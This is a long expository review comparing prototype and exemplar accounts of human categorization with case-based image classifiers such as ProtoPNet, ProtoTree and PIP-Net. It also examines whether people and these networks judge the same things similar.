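In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) taught 29 people to recognize two species of cartoon animal while scanning their brains. The animals had eight features with two possible values each, and every training animal differed from its species' most typical form in two features. People studied labeled animals without responding and took tests along the way.

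In the first half of learning, the two models fitted 66% of the participants about equally well. The prototype model fitted best for 56% in the second half and 66% in the final test. Unlike Smith and Minda's students, these participants did not move toward the exemplar model. They had trained on animals fairly close to the average, which encourages people to form a prototype, and they spent much less time correcting errors.

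Even so, the prototype model does not explain all of the participants' behavior. During learning, they classified 83% of the studied animals correctly but only 77% of new animals that were just as far from the typical form. The model predicts no such difference, because it includes no record of which animals a person has seen. Brain scans taken during learning also showed activity that matched the prototype model in some regions and the exemplar model in others.

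In a later experiment, reported in *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024) showed 71 students eight cartoon animals and told them to remember the specific background scene that went with each one. Four of the scenes were forests and four were mountains. Nobody told the students that the forest animals formed one category and the mountain animals another. Afterward, the students had to say whether old and new animals lived in forests or mountains.

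The students were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The prototype model fitted 41 students best (58%) and the exemplar model 14 (20%). Both models fitted one student about equally well, and neither did reliably better than chance for the remaining 15 (21%). The students also classified the two most typical animals, which they had never seen, more accurately than the animals they had been trying to memorize.

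These labels are less certain than the percentages make them seem. Houser and colleagues used a lenient standard, choosing one model over the other whenever chance alone would produce so large a difference in fit less than 25% of the time. The students best fitted by the prototype model also may not have used only averages, since they, too, did better on old animals than on new ones equally far from the typical form.

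The type of training may affect which model fits people best. In an earlier study with the same animals, people learned the categories directly from feedback, and the prototype model best fitted 73% of them, compared with 10% for the exemplar model. Houser and colleagues then randomly assigned 135 new students to learn from feedback or to memorize scenes. The exemplar model again best fitted somewhat more of those who memorized scenes, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

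With other materials, the exemplar model can fit more people than the prototype model. Blank and Bayer (2022), in *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, asked 62 people whether patterns of dots belonged to a single category. The exemplar model fitted clearly better for 20 of them and the prototype model for 12, while neither fitted clearly better for the other 30. The three groups were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone could not identify which model described a person better. In 29 participants, brain scans showed signs of both prototype and exemplar memory.

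The models are hard to tell apart partly because they agree about typical items, so a person who relied entirely on remembered animals would still fit the prototype model fairly well. In Blank and Bayer's data, each model's predictions correlated with people's answers at about 0.8 on average. Experimenters need items on which the models disagree, and ordinary categories may contain few of those.

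### Photographs and rocks

Nonsense words and cartoon animals have a handful of features that the experimenter chose. Photographs have no such predefined features, so applying the models to them first requires a way to describe each image as a set of numbers.

*Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared exemplar and prototype models on 302,778 human decisions about whether small photographs showed a bird or a plane. The photographs were represented by a neural network's internal features. An exemplar model predicted people's decisions best, but several prototype models were nearly as accurate.

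For a larger study in 2020, Battleday and colleagues collected CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 decisions by 2,570 people about 10,000 photographs, or about 50 per photograph. The photographs show ten kinds of things, such as cats, dogs, ships and trucks. They are only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard to recognize even when enlarged. People agreed about most of them, and when they disagreed it was often over cats and dogs or over cars and trucks.

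The researchers described every photograph in five ways. Two descriptions came from AlexNet and DenseNet, networks trained to label photographs. The others were the raw pixels, a hand-designed summary of local edges, and the features of a network that had learned to generate images without seeing any labels. For each description, the prototype models compared a photograph with one average per category, and the exemplar models compared it with each category's 1,000 individual photographs. The more flexible versions of both could also adjust their attention weights to fit people's choices.

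The choice of features mattered far more than the choice between averages and exemplars. The models predicted human decisions well with features from AlexNet or DenseNet, and poorly with any of the other three feature sets. Of the five, only these two came from networks trained on labeled photographs. The number of dimensions does not explain the difference, since the edge summary had about as many as DenseNet. The type of network does not explain it either, because the image generator was built from similar layers.

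Within each description, the flexible prototype models did about as well as the exemplar models. The best prototype model identified people's second most common answer about 2 percentage points more often than the exemplar model. These results would be surprising in a laboratory task with three or four features, where exemplar models can learn complicated boundaries that prototype models cannot.

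Extra dimensions reduce the exemplar model's advantage. Suppose one kind of bird has a head and tail of the same color, and another has a head and tail of different colors. If a model's only features are head color and tail color, the two kinds may have identical averages, as in Type II. If it also has a feature for whether the colors match, the averages are far apart, and comparing each bird with them classifies it perfectly. With hundreds of features, there are many more ways to separate categories by their averages. In simulations of complex categories, Battleday and colleagues found that with few dimensions, the exemplar model became more accurate than the prototype model as the number of training examples grew, but with many dimensions and many examples, the two were equally accurate.

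The researchers acknowledge another reason for the tie. Networks like AlexNet and DenseNet learn features that let a simple boundary separate the categories, which helps any model that uses averages. The models also tied when they used pixels and edges, descriptions that involve no such training. But all the models predicted people's behavior poorly from those descriptions, so that tie is weak evidence about how people categorize.

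CIFAR-10H also doesn't show how any one person categorized the photographs. The roughly 50 decisions about each photograph came from different people, so the averages could combine different strategies. The participants had also learned what cats and trucks look like long before the experiment. The exemplar model therefore uses photographs as a substitute for their real memories, which no experimenter could list.

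Studies of rocks avoid some of these problems, because most people know little about geology and have to learn the categories during the experiment. *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database* describes the 360 pictures used in this work, which show 12 examples each of 30 types of rock, such as marble, granite and obsidian. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel varied which examples novices studied and then tested them on others, so the researchers knew which rocks each person could have remembered.

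In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* (2022), Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar compared both models on rocks. Their space also has many dimensions, but its features come from people's judgments of how similar pairs of rocks looked and their ratings of individual rocks on particular dimensions. The exemplar model fit human behavior better in this study.

A large number of dimensions therefore does not guarantee that the two models will fit equally well. The rock studies differ from CIFAR-10H in several ways, including the source of the features, the control over what people had seen and the familiarity of the categories. Nobody yet knows which of these differences explains the different result. The evidence favors exemplar models for novices learning types of rock, while either model fits well for everyday things in photographs if it has suitable features.

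### Modeling changes of strategy

Researchers have recently used models to try to explain why people appear to change strategy. MacLellan and colleagues use a program called Cobweb, which arranges what it has learned in a tree. The leaves hold individual items, and each branching point holds a summary of everything below it. To classify an item, Cobweb combines predictions from the parts of the tree that best match the item, so it can use both averages and exemplars.

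When the program learned Smith and Minda's nonsense words, it misclassified the exceptions at first and got them right later, as the students had. This happened because the program initially merged each exception into a summary of similar words, and formed a separate concept for it only after enough repetitions. A single system can therefore produce what looks like a switch between two systems.

The timing, however, depended on a setting that controls how much evidence is required to shift the program from its assumption that all feature values are equally likely. With the setting below 0.6, the program classified every exception correctly from the first segment. The researchers chose a value of 2 because it reproduced the human pattern, but used 0.1 for Medin and Schaffer's experiments. The model shows how a gradual change could happen, but does not predict when it will happen in a new task.

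Jagadish and colleagues had a language model write about 10,000 classification problems like those people meet in everyday life, such as deciding whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein content. They trained a neural network to learn each new problem from examples, then gave it Smith and Minda's task and fitted the prototype and exemplar models to its answers. Neither model fitted better at the beginning, but the exemplar model fitted better after practice. The network reproduced the students' growing reliance on exemplars but not their early preference for averages.

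Jagadish and colleagues also tested which of several models best explained individual choices in a replication of the same experiment. Their network was the best fit for an estimated 32% of people, Nosofsky's generalized context model (an exemplar model) for 24%, and a rule model for 20%. For Shepard's six types, the network was the best fit for 43% and a model that groups items into clusters for 41%. No model best described most people in either experiment.

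People's strategies vary with the person, the stage of learning and the structure of the categories, so "reasons like a human" does not describe a single procedure. Early in Smith and Minda's experiment, a student would probably have put *wysezo* with *wysero*, as a classifier that stores averages would. By the end, the same student would probably have put it with *gafuzi*, as a classifier that stores individual words could. Students who learned the four-word categories never showed the early pattern, and the prototype model still fit many people in the cartoon-animal studies best after training. Anyone who claims that a network resembles people therefore has to specify which people, at what stage of learning and on which categories. For photographs, they also have to specify which features the comparison uses, because the features affected the match with human decisions more than the choice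 between averages and exemplars did.

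## What prototype networks compute, and which account each resembles

Case-based classifiers differ about as much as the accounts of human categorization do. Some compare an input with averages, some compare it with whole examples or pieces of them, and some put it through a series of tests. ProtoPNet is a good place to start because many later networks that compare image parts modify its design.

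### From a photograph to class scores

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet by replacing the final layers of an ordinary image network. They resize each bird photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, and the network turns it into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. Each patch is a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1. The network compares every patch with each of its 2,000 learned prototypes, which are vectors of the same length, for a total of 98,000 comparisons per photograph.

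Each comparison gives a squared distance,

d² = (z₁ − p₁)² + (z₂ − p₂)² + …

where z is the patch's vector and p is the learned prototype. The formula has no attention weights, unlike the human models. Training can have the same effect, though, by spreading patches out along some dimensions and squeezing them together along others. The result is fixed once training ends, whereas people can shift their attention from one task to the next.

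The network then converts the squared distance into a similarity score:

score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when a patch matches exactly. The scores below use ε = 0.0001.

| Squared distance | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9.21 | 4.61 | 2.40 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

On this scale, the woodpecker's head, which scored 6.499, would have been at a squared distance of about 0.0014 from its stored counterpart, and the wing, which scored 4.392, at about 0.012.

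Similarity also falls with distance in the human models, but the curve has a different shape. With a sensitivity of 1, exponential similarity drops from 1 for an identical item to 0.37 at a distance of 1. ProtoPNet's score drops from 9.21 to 0.69 over the same distance, so a near-exact match counts for much more relative to a fair one. At long distances, ProtoPNet's score falls more slowly than exponential similarity. When the distance grows from 4 to 8, about a quarter of ProtoPNet's score remains, compared with only 2% of the exponential similarity, so many poor matches can still add up in ProtoPNet.

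For each learned prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 patch scores, regardless of where that patch is in the photograph. A prototype of a head can therefore match a head anywhere in the photograph, and one patch can be the best match for several prototypes. Each class has a weight for every prototype, and its total is the weighted sum of the 2,000 scores. *Beyond L₂* (2026) describes part-prototype networks in general as a best match over patches followed by a weighted sum, with only the similarity measure left open.

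### One close match against three fair ones

Suppose classes A and B each have three learned prototypes. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. For a new photograph, the best matches are as follows.

| | Squared distances | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.1, 4, 4 | 2.40, 0.22, 0.22 | 2.84 |
| Class B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 2.94 |

The network chooses B, although the closest single match belongs to A, so someone who predicted its output from the closest match alone would be wrong. The margin, the gap between the two highest class scores, is only 0.10. If A's closest match had been at a squared distance of 0.089 instead of 0.1, the network would have chosen A.

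If exponential similarity replaces the logarithmic score, B still scores higher at a sensitivity of 1 or 2, but A scores higher at 3. Two people who agree on every distance could therefore choose different classes because one gives more weight to close matches.

B's three matches also may not be three separate pieces of evidence. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) show a ProtoPNet class in which six of the ten learned prototypes depict nearly identical wing patterns. A single patch of wing in a new photograph could be the best match for all six and raise the total six times. They also found that five of the ten prototypes for the American goldfinch depicted background.

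### Training and the replacement step

Training has three stages, which researchers can repeat. In the first, the network adjusts its features and its learned prototypes together. The class weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own learned prototypes and −0.5 for all others, so resembling another species counts against a bird. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

- The classification loss is high when the network gives the correct species a low probability.
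- The cluster cost is the squared distance between a photograph's patches and the learned prototypes of its own species, counting only the closest pair.
- The separation cost is the same quantity for the learned prototypes of other species, with a minus sign, so training increases that distance.

The costs are averaged over all training photographs, and two constants set their weight relative to the classification loss. Only the closest pair of patch and prototype counts, so a woodpecker photograph can have a low cluster cost even if only one of its 49 patches is near a single woodpecker prototype.

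At this point a learned prototype can be any vector, including one that no patch of any photograph has. The second stage, the replacement step, swaps each learned prototype for the vector of the nearest patch in the training photographs of its own species, so the network can display a real patch whose vector it uses. The third stage adjusts the class weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights for other species' learned prototypes toward 0. Chen and colleagues include the penalty so that the network relies less on reasoning that a bird must be one species because it doesn't look like another.

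Replacing the learned prototypes could change the network's decisions because it moves the points from which the network measures distance. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct decision stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly, the class weights are 1 and 0, and the margin is large enough. With ten learned prototypes per class, their bound requires a margin of more than 13.9 even in the most favorable case. With three per class, it requires more than 4.2, and the margin in the example is 0.10. Decisions with smaller margins may also stay correct, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

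The only measurements here come from a related network. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, which arranges learned prototypes in a decision tree and replaces each with the nearest image patch once, after training. On the bird photographs, the average distance between a learned prototype and its nearest patch was 0.002, and accuracy stayed at 82.2% after the replacement.

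### Fragments of exemplars

After replacement, each of ProtoPNet's learned prototypes is, in psychological terms, a fragment of an exemplar rather than a prototype. A stored woodpecker head, for example, comes from one bird in one photograph, whereas a psychological prototype would be an average of many heads and might not match any real woodpecker.

Some of the network's designers classify such models differently. In *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019) place a close relative of ProtoPNet under the "prototype" approach because it compares parts of images rather than whole instances. They follow the psychologist Paul Bloom, who describes that approach as relying on properties such as redness or having legs. They add that the model could also count as case-based, since its parts come from real training images. *Deep Prototype Learning*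 (2026), a survey of medical imaging, calls a model case-based only if its prototypes represent whole patient examples. These disagreements are mostly about whether part of a case counts as a case. None of these works claims that the stored patch is an average.

A more serious objection is that ProtoPNet stores very little. For each species, it keeps ten of the roughly 1,500 patches in about 30 training photographs, whereas the exemplar model uses every remembered member of a category.

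The selection also favors central patches. If the patches stayed fixed and only the cluster cost mattered, the best position for a learned prototype would be the average of the patches closest to it, because the average minimizes the total squared distance. The learned prototypes would then resemble the cluster averages in SUSTAIN, until each was replaced by a real patch near its average.

The earlier bird example shows how much this matters. Kind A had stripes of 1, 2 and 9 millimeters, and kind B had stripes of 6, 6.5 and 7. Suppose a network can store only one stripe per kind. It starts from the averages, 4 and 6.5, and replaces them with the nearest real stripes, 2 and 6.5. A network that can store two per kind might keep 2 and 9 for A, and 6.5 and 7 for B. ProtoPNet's scores give the following answers for the two new birds.

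| | Stripe of 8.5 | Stripe of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype model | B | A |
| Exemplar model | A | B |
| One average per kind, replaced by the nearest real stripe | B | B |
| Two real stripes per kind | A | B |

With one stored stripe per kind, the network matches neither model of human categorization. Replacing the average with a stored stripe changes its answer for the new bird at 4.5, because the stripe stored for A is farther from that bird than the average was. With two stripes per kind, the network gives the same answers as the exemplar model, but only because it kept the unusual A bird with a stripe of 9. The exemplar model always includes that bird, whereas ProtoPNet includes an unusual case only if training happens to place a learned prototype near it. The cluster cost makes this somewhat more likely, because a photograph far from every learned prototype of its species adds a large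 squared distance. In a real network, the features also change during training, so patches from unusual birds may end up close to those from typical birds.

ProtoPNet also differs from the exemplar account in how it combines parts. The exemplar model compares whole items, and one important mismatch can outweigh many matches. ProtoPNet adds up scores for parts that may come from ten different photographs. A missing part lowers a class's total by no more than that part's score, and the network doesn't record which parts belonged to the same bird.

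This can make some categories impossible to separate. In the earlier example, two kinds of bird differ only in whether the head and tail match in color. If the colors are black and white, both kinds include birds with black heads, white heads, black tails and white tails, so a network that stores all four fragments for each kind scores every new bird equally for both. Someone who remembers whole birds can tell the two kinds apart, but the network can do so only if a patch's vector also carries information about the rest of the bird.

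ProtoPNet is therefore closest to the exemplar account in what it stores, but it combines the evidence more like a model that adds up a category's typical features one at a time.

### Averages, whole examples, tests and scoring sheets

The network closest to the prototype account was designed for few-shot learning, in which a classifier must learn new classes from a handful of labeled examples. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) averages the vectors of each class's examples and converts an input's distances from these averages into probabilities, using the same exponential choice rule as the prototype model. If stripe length were the only feature and the network used plain distance, it would give the 8.5 and 4.5 birds probabilities of 0.08 and 0.82 of being A, exactly as the prototype model does. Unlike that model, the network learns the space in which it takes the averages,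 by training on many small tasks with classes drawn from its training data.

Nearest-neighbor classifiers are closer to the exemplar account. They store the training cases and give a new input the label of the closest one, or the most common label among the closest few. A classifier that uses one neighbor labels the 8.5 bird A, because the closest case is the A bird with a stripe of 9. With three neighbors the label is B, because the next two closest are B birds. The number of neighbors acts much like sensitivity in the exemplar model, because it determines how much one close case can outweigh several others.

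*Matching networks* compare an input with every labeled example, too, but give closer ones more weight. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) describes the output as a weighted combination of the stored labels. In the simplest version,

P(A) = (sum of exp(cos) over the stored A examples) / (sum of exp(cos) over all stored examples)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the input's vector and the example's. This is the exemplar model's choice rule with γ = 1. However, a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so an example pointing in the same direction as the input counts 2.72 and one pointing in the opposite direction still counts 0.37. Eight completely opposite examples would outweigh one perfect match, by 2.94 to 2.72. The exemplar model avoids this when sensitivity is high.

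Matching networks can also give the same input different vectors in different tasks, because the function that produces the vector can use the whole set of stored examples, as *User Intent Classification using Memory Networks* (2017) notes. This is a little like a person attending to different features in different tasks. When each class has only one example, that example is also the class average, and *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) points out that prototypical and matching networks become equivalent. An experiment with one example per class therefore can't show which human account such a network resembles.

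ProtoTree is closest to the rule account. Each branching point in the tree has one learned prototype, and the network measures the distance d between that prototype and the nearest patch in the photograph. During training, every photograph goes down both branches, with a weight of exp(−d) for the branch that means the part is present and 1 − exp(−d) for the other. At test time, the network can take only the branch with the larger weight, so the part counts as present when exp(−d) is above 0.5, or d is below 0.69. Nauta and colleagues found that taking one branch gave the same answer as weighting both for 98.7% of bird photographs.

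A cutoff gives different results from a sum. In the example above, A's best match is at a distance of 0.32 (the square root of 0.1), and B's three matches are all at 0.77. A tree using these distances would treat A's closest part as present and all three of B's as absent. Once a failed test has sent the network down a branch, a close match elsewhere in the tree cannot make up for it.

ProtoTree can also use the absence of a part as evidence. In one example, it identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. A birdwatcher could follow that rule, but the network actually tests distances from stored patches, which people can't judge by eye. Some of its tests also would not appear in a field guide. One separated gray catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water around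 them.

PIP-Net works more like a scoring sheet. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues trained the network to assign each patch mostly to one of several hundred part detectors. Each detector's presence score, between 0 and 1, is its best match anywhere in the photograph. For each class, the network multiplies these scores by weights that are never negative and adds the results. If two parts have scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and weights of 2 and 1, the class total is 2.6.

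PIP-Net uses detectors rather than comparing inputs with stored patches, and the training patches it displays illustrate what a detector responds to. Its decisions are therefore explained with cases but only loosely based on them. Among the accounts of human categorization, it most resembles Rosch and Mervis's attribute totals, except that PIP-Net learns weights that separate the classes instead of counting how many members have each attribute.

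Before PIP-Net learns the classes, it learns to assign corresponding patches in two altered versions of the same photograph to the same part detector. The alterations are ones that people would ignore, so this stage indirectly brings human judgments of similarity into training.

Because the class scores start from zero and are not converted into shares of a total, all of them can stay near zero. PIP-Net can then reject an image without classifying it, whereas the choice rule in models of human categorization always divides the probability among the available categories. With thresholds that accepted 95% of pet photographs, a PIP-Net trained on pets also accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

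Recent versions use transformers or parts of them. A transformer uses self-attention to update each patch's vector with information from other patches. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes one adaptation of ProtoPNet that uses a transformer to extract features. Lin and Wright instead add self-attention to a conventional image network and give each of a class's ten learned prototypes a separate set of features, to make the prototypes depict different parts of the bird. Their accuracy on the bird photographs was 81.6%, compared with 76.1% for ProtoPNet. The similarity score and the weighted sum are the same as in ProtoPNet.

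Self-attention differs from the attention weights in the human models because it mixes information from different parts of the image. It could solve the problem of the birds with matching heads and tails, because the vector for a head patch could include the color of the tail. A person who saw only the two matched heads would then miss part of the reason for the match.

| Design | What it stores | How it measures similarity | How it combines evidence | Nearest human account |
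|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prototypical network | One average per class | Distance from the average | Exponential choice rule | Prototype |
| Nearest-neighbor classifier | All training cases | Distance from each case | Label of the closest case or cases | Exemplar, with high sensitivity if it uses one neighbor |
| Matching network | All labeled examples for the task | Cosine | Sum over examples | Exemplar, with low sensitivity |
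| ProtoPNet | Ten real patches per class | Logarithmic score of squared distance | Weighted sum of best matches | Exemplar in what it stores, but adds up parts |
| ProtoTree | One real patch per test | exp(−d), with a cutoff at test time | Sequence of tests | Rule |
| PIP-Net | Part detectors and class weights | Presence score from 0 to 1 | Weighted sum that can stay near zero | Prototype, as a list of typical attributes |
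| ProtoPNet with self-attention (Lin and Wright) | Ten learned prototypes per class | ProtoPNet's score, on features that mix patches | Weighted sum of best matches | Same as ProtoPNet |

ProtoPool, a similar design that Schlinge and colleagues also describe, differs in other ways that affect the comparison. Several classes can share a learned prototype, and each prototype's score is its best match in the photograph minus its average match. A prototype showing a patch of sky therefore gets a low score if it matches almost everywhere.

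### Are ordinary networks case-based too?

Ordinary networks also learn from cases, even though they do not store them. Their last layer usually multiplies each feature by a weight for the class, adds up the results and adds a constant. A comparison with class averages can have the same form. The squared distance between an input z and an average c is

|z|² − 2(c · z) + |c|²

where c · z multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. The first term is the same for every class, so the choice depends only on a weighted sum of the input's features and a constant. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* accordingly describes prototypical networks as linear models. By the same algebra, an ordinary last layer can be read as comparing an input with one vector per class, plus a bias toward some classes. But nothing requires that vector to be the average of the class or to resemble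 any of its members.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, ask whether the decisions of ordinary networks can be traced to individual training cases. They start from case-based decision theory, in which a person judges an action by how well it turned out in past cases and gives more relevant cases more weight. The theory gives action a in situation x the value

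U(x, a) = ω₁(x)r₁(a) + ω₂(x)r₂(a) + …

where r₁(a) is the return from action a in the first case and ω₁(x) is that case's relevance to x. Relevance can be zero but not negative.

Yan and colleagues get a similar formula for a network by taking the features from its last hidden layer and fitting a new linear model that predicts each action's return. The model's score for an action is the sum of the training cases' returns for that action, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficients depend on the features of the new input and of the training cases, but not on the action.

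Such a sum follows from the mathematics of fitting a linear model and would exist for any features, even those of an untrained network, so it is not evidence that the network compares cases. The relevant test is whether the coefficients behave like similarities.

A straight line through three points shows why they may not. Suppose three birds have stripes of 1, 2 and 3 millimeters and weights of w₁, w₂ and w₃. Fitting a line by least squares and extending it to a stripe of 4 predicts a weight of

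−0.67w₁ + 0.33w₂ + 1.33w₃

The bird with the shortest stripe has a negative coefficient. If it had been heavier, the line would have been flatter and the prediction for the new bird would have been lower. The coefficient cannot be a degree of similarity, because a remembered bird unlike the new one should have little influence on the prediction, and making it heavier should not lower the prediction.

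A past case with a positive coefficient can still count against an action. If the action turned out badly in that case, multiplying the coefficient by the poor return lowers the action's score, as it should under the theory. ProtoPNet's initial weights of −0.5 are also compatible with similarity, because the network first measures resemblance to another species and then counts it against the class. In an ordinary network, the coefficient itself can be negative before the return enters the calculation, which makes it hard to interpret as a similarity.

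Yan and colleagues found negative coefficients for all 250 inputs they examined from a task in which a network chose among low, medium and high bids in an electricity market. On average, 44% of an input's coefficients were negative. Setting these to zero would give a formula that fits the theory, but it might change the decision. The upper bound on the resulting error was typically 54 times the margin, which is too large to rule out a changed decision, although the actual error may be much smaller.

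In their controlled experiment, the researchers generated the training data with a case-based rule that compared each input with 20 stored cases. The fitted scores correlated with the rule's scores at 0.996, yet every input tested had at least one negative coefficient. This is clearer evidence that a network can learn to give nearly the same answers as a case-based decision maker even when its scores don't break down into terms that work like similarities.

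These results come from small networks with at most three hidden layers, and the researchers constructed the returns themselves. The coefficients also describe the fitted model rather than the network's last layer. The fitted model and the network produced the same action for 95% to 99% of inputs in three tasks based on real data, so the fitted model is a good guide to the network's decisions, but it may not show how the network reaches them.

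A short list of influential cases can mislead even when the coefficients are positive. For one bidding decision, Yan and colleagues list three training cases that supported the chosen bid and three that opposed it, all with positive coefficients. Together, the six favored the runner-up by 0.70. The network's choice depended on the other 13,426 cases, which favored the chosen bid by 8.70.

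## Whether the network and people find the same things similar

A case-based explanation makes sense to people only if they see the resemblance that the network measured. But a network trained only to classify keeps the features that separate the classes, while people also notice many features that don't.

Suppose two kinds of bird, A and B, can be told apart by the length of a wing stripe, and both kinds include brown and gray birds. Color doesn't help with the labels, so training may shrink its effect on distance to almost nothing. The stored cases include two birds of kind A, a gray one with a 2-millimeter stripe and a brown one with a 3-millimeter stripe. A new bird is brown and has a 2-millimeter stripe. The network's closest case is the gray bird, but a person who notices color more than a 1-millimeter difference in stripe length will find the brown bird more similar. The person and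 the network both label the new bird A, even though they match it to different cases.

Something like this happens in real networks. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, trained several case-based classifiers on photographs with 20 broad labels, such as "tree", and withheld the five narrower labels within each, such as "oak" and "pine". They then checked how often the stored photograph that a network ranked first had the same narrow label as the input. For ProtoPFormer, the best of the existing networks they tested, the narrow labels matched 19.5% of the time. Picking at random from the correct broad category would produce a match 20% of the time, so the tree that ProtoPFormer ranked first did not indicate what kind of tree was in the input.

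### Differences that people barely see

A network can also rely on differences that people overlook. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) demonstrated this with JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, heavily compressed all the photographs of those species, and trained three versions of ProtoPNet on the resulting dataset. Traces of compression now helped to identify a bird's species, because they ruled out half of the species.

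The researchers then took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly and noted which learned prototype scored highest. When they substituted the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to people, that prototype's score dropped sharply and accuracy fell. A viewer reading the explanation for a compressed photograph would see one bird's head matched with another's and could not tell that compression had contributed to the score.

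The experimenters planted this clue, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training data contain such clues. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that they could appear when images come from different sources. For example, if most of the X-rays showing pneumonia came from one hospital, a network could learn to recognize that hospital's scanner. People would also find a strange match harder to spot in an X-ray than in a photograph of a bird.

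Changes too small for people to see can also make ProtoPNet match a learned prototype with a part of the bird that looks nothing like it. Training on altered images reduced both problems but made the network less accurate.

### Human similarity changes with the comparison

People judge similarity differently in different contexts, so a network has no single fixed measure to copy. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity cannot be a distance, because people's judgments depend on context and are asymmetric. Someone may say that a son looks like his father but find it odd to say that the father looks like his son, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. Distances can still fit human judgments very well if the attention weights change with the context, as Nosofsky found. But changing the weights doesn't explain the asymmetry, because the reweighted distance is still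 symmetric.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of reweighting to modern networks in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. They used data from people who saw a photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. From each trial, the researchers took the two chosen photographs and one the person had passed over, and models had to guess which of the three was the odd one out. In one trial, the central photograph showed a deer, and the person chose a dog and a horse-drawn cart over a canoe. A model that ignored the deer left out the dog, because the cart and the canoe are both vehicles.

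The table gives the share of human choices that each model predicted. Random guessing would predict 33%. The "human-aligned" versions had extra training on human similarity judgments.

| Network | Original features | One adjustment for all contexts | Adjustment that varies with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained on labels | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |
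| SigLIP, trained on images with text | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |

The network trained on labels started only about 5 percentage points above chance. Extra training on human judgments improved it greatly, and accounting for context improved every network further.

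The gain from context is hard to interpret because the correct answer was always the photograph that the person had not picked as similar to the central one. A model given the central photograph could do well by finding the photograph least like it, without any change in how similar the other two are to each other. Each trial also has only one person's answer, so some of the errors may reflect differences between people. Even so, a classifier with one fixed distance will sometimes disagree with people only because they are comparing the same images in a different context.

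### Whether people accept the matches

Davoodi and colleagues asked people to compare the matches that part-prototype networks make. Each match consisted of a learned prototype and the region of a new photograph that the network had paired with it. The researchers used the prototypes that mattered most to the network's decision. On each trial, participants saw two matches from different methods and picked the one whose prototype and region seemed conceptually closer, or answered "both" or "none". The photographs showed birds, cars, and wild and domestic cats and dogs.

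In a separate experiment, participants judged the learned prototypes on their own. They accepted a prototype if it marked a relevant and identifying part of the bird, car or animal.

| Network | Prototypes accepted on their own | Matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% |

TesNet is a variant of ProtoPNet that pushes the prototypes of each class to differ from one another. People could almost always make sense of its prototypes, but they accepted fewer than half of its matches. The gap was even larger for ProtoTree. Evidently, people can understand a prototype without knowing what the network will treat as similar to it.

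The instructions may have lowered these figures, since participants first read that they should pick the closer match and some may have chosen only one when both were acceptable. The results suggest this didn't happen often. If it had, a network's matches should have been accepted least when the alternative came from a strong competitor. But people accepted 49% of ProtoPNet's matches when the alternative came from TesNet, which had the highest acceptance rate overall, and only 31% when it came from ACE, a method that groups similar image patches without classifying anything, which had the lowest.

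Acceptance was generally low, and this finding is more reliable than the differences between methods. When participants had to choose between ProtoPNet's match and ACE's, they preferred ProtoPNet's 87% of the time. When they could also answer "both" or "none", they accepted 31% of ProtoPNet's matches and 29% of ACE's. No method's acceptance rate rose much above 50% against any competitor. People who reject a match can still read its score and add it to the others, but they would have had trouble predicting that the network would make the match.

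### When similar cases make people less accurate

When a network and people find different things similar, the network's examples can hurt people's performance. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that people could do worse at a task with a network's nearest neighbors than with random examples.

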